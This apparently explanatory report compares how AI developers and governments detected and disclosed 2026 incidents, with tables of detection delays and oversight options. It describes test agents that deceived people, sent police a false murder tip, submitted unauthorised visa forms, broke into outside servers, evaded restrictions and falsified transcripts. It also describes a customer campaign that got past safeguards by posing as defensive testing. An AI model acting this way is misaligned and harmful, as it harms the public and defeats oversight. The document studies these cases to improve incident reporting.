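In one case, a government did not need a company to report the misconduct because it was running the test itself. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI with reduced safeguards when it found them pressuring a person whose approval they needed, as part of a task that nobody had authorised. Liu and Gold reported for CNN that Anthropic's model used false identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code.

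### Forms on government websites

Late on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one of those pages had a form for witnesses. The model claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe a suspect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the model's instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms in general.

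Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police had never investigated it because it had gone to spam. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, as Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*. The first was submitted in May and the other 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had processed none of them when they came to light.

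Anthropic made its public disclosure on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report also describes models that exploited basic flaws to run commands on outside servers, and models that got around restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic considers these actions much less serious than the break-ins and says their real-world effects were minimal. It told the White House and the agencies concerned, and turned off live internet access for its internal tests.

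As in the roofing errand, different parties held the false statement and the record that explained it. But here the recipients of the statement were public bodies, so governments already had half of the evidence.

### Misuse by customers

The companies' reports on customer misuse mostly describe people who used a model as a tool. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published in October 2025, OpenAI wrote that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and then demanded money from them.

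Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from November 2025, describes the most detailed case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. The group divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent on their own, and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. In the ten days after detecting the group, Anthropic closed accounts, warned victims and contacted the authorities.

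Anthropic published its account about two months after it detected the campaign. Companies probably find these reports easier to publish than reports about their own tests, because the wrongdoer is a customer and the company can present itself as having stopped the crime. But the companies choose which cases to publish, and their reports do not show how much misuse went undetected.

A company may also decide not to report what it finds. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in Canada over conversations about gun violence, but decided the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI contacted the police afterwards. The case did not involve an AI agent, but it shows how much can depend on where a company sets its reporting threshold.

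### California's first year of reports

The public has not yet seen any results from California's incident-reporting law. The reports are exempt from public records requests. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, without company names, starting in 2027.

The summary may not include the year's most serious incident. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test that OpenAI was running, but *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found this less certain. The break-in had not caused the kind of harm that most of the law's categories require, so it could fall only under the category for a model that deceives its developer. The exclusion covers tests designed to produce such deception, and it might not apply here because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill.

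When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. A month later, METR found falsified transcripts, which made it more likely that the deception part of the law's definition applied. The finding did not settle whether the break-in showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law also requires. A company must decide whether an incident is reportable, using evidence that only it holds, and the state cannot easily check that decision.

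Arnold and Llerena also list what a useful report would explain, including how the company detected the breach, how long that took and whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI's voluntary report covers all three, though a Californian report would not have to cover any of them.

### How long detection took

The table includes only cases with enough dates to compare. For cases that companies disclosed publicly, the last column gives the latest date by which a government could have known.

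| Case | Setting | When it happened | Who found it, and when | Delay | When a government knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Testing | 9–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, about 13 July; OpenAI, 20 July | About 4 days; 11 days | By 20 July, from Hugging Face |
| Break-in by early Claude Opus 4.6 | Testing | January 2026 | Anthropic, August | About 7 months | By 9 September |
| Break-in by Anthropic's research model | Testing | June 2026 | Anthropic, late July | At least 3 weeks | By 30 July |
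| False homicide tip | Testing | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, 28 September | 72 days | Early October |
| Visa applications | Testing | One in May, 19 in August 2026 | Anthropic, by 9 October | Up to 5 months | By 9 October |
| Espionage using Claude | Customer use | September 2025 | Anthropic, mid-September | Unclear | Within about 10 days of detection |
| Violent ChatGPT conversations | Customer use | June 2025 | OpenAI, June 2025 | Short | February 2026 |

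The victim of the Hugging Face break-in found it within days because the attack disrupted systems its staff were watching. The false tip in a spam folder took far longer to find because nobody was watching for it. Detection was quicker in the two customer cases, perhaps because companies had built monitoring for customer accounts before they built it for their own tests. But the companies chose to publish these cases or had to explain them, so the comparison may make the companies look better than they are.

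If a customer's agent had sent the homicide tip through the ordinary API, Anthropic would normally have deleted the record in August, more than a month before it found the record of the actual tip.

### Which kind of access would have helped

The next table shows whether each of the three kinds of government access would have revealed each case, assuming the law covers testing. If the law covered only customers' data, none of them would have revealed any of the testing cases.

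| Case | Event report | On-request access | Continuous feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes, if the law covered warning signs inside the company | Not before Hugging Face raised the alarm | Possibly, if it included network records and somebody acted quickly |
| Anthropic's break-ins | No, because nobody had noticed them | Slightly sooner, once OpenAI's disclosure gave a reason to ask | Yes, if the records showed which runs should have been offline |
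| Homicide tip and visa applications | No, because nobody had noticed them | No, because the recipients suspected nothing | Yes, if it recorded forms and the sites that received them |
| Espionage using Claude | By a few days at most | No | Possibly, if it linked accounts at several companies |
| Violent ChatGPT conversations | Yes, if the law required reports of possible violence | No | Only if somebody picked this account out from many others |

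An event report would have been most useful at OpenAI, but only if reportable events were defined broadly. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. This would probably have met the definition of a control incident that federal agencies published in October, which does not require harm to outsiders. OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July under a 72-hour deadline, the day the agents reached the internet again, but could have waited until 20 July under a 15-day deadline, a week after the break-in ended.

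A continuous feed as slow as the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would have left little time to act. Regulators would have received the raw records for 8 July within two days, and the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The corrected and linked records would have arrived only after the break-in ended on 13 July. The agents also reached the internet through a service meant for installing software, so a simple list of tool calls might have looked normal.

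On-request access would have been most useful just after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. An authority could then have asked every other developer whether its test agents had reached the internet. Anthropic checked this on its own and disclosed three incidents nine days later. Google's break-ins did not become public until September, and a compulsory request might have revealed them sooner.

The government forms are the best argument for a government telemetry feed. Test agents should rarely submit anything to a public body, so a fixed rule that listed every such submission would have produced a short list, which officials could have checked against the forms they had received. The same rule would work badly for customers' agents, because many people will legitimately use agents to apply for visas or renew licences.

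### Incidents nobody has looked for

A search can miss misconduct that its designers did not think to look for. On 9 September, Anthropic reported that it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as the four break-ins. It found the homicide tip 19 days later. Either the search did not include that run, or a false tip did not count as serious enough.

After the break-in, OpenAI similarly reviewed the reasoning traces from training runs that had helped to produce the research model. Agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to use. Unauthorised communication between agents had not become much more common, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have shared, had risen sharply. The evidence existed before July, but OpenAI measured these trends only afterwards.

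Least is known about agents that misbehave while working for ordinary customers. Few cases have been documented, which may mean that the safeguards work. OpenAI found that the instructions and software customers get could reduce its models' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100, but this was a preliminary in-house test of only one kind of misconduct. Cases may also go undetected. Small false statements on web forms, for example, would cause few complaints, and under zero data retention contracts the developer often has no conversations to search.

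Open-weight models leave even less evidence. According to Matias and Zhang, University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The models' developers would have no log of such an attack.

In principle, two separate searches of the same logs can give an estimate of what both missed. If the first finds *a* incidents, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is:

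*N* = *ab* / *m*

Anthropic's first search found three break-ins, and its wider second search found those three and one more. The capture-recapture formula estimates the total as 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would leave none to be found. That estimate is valid only if the searches are independent and every incident is equally likely to be found, but Anthropic ran both searches, the first covered far fewer transcripts, and the company already knew about all four incidents when it designed the second.

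A search by outsiders would be a better test. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four break-ins for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they happened. Unlike the investigators at OpenAI, METR will therefore be able to look for incidents the company has not already found.
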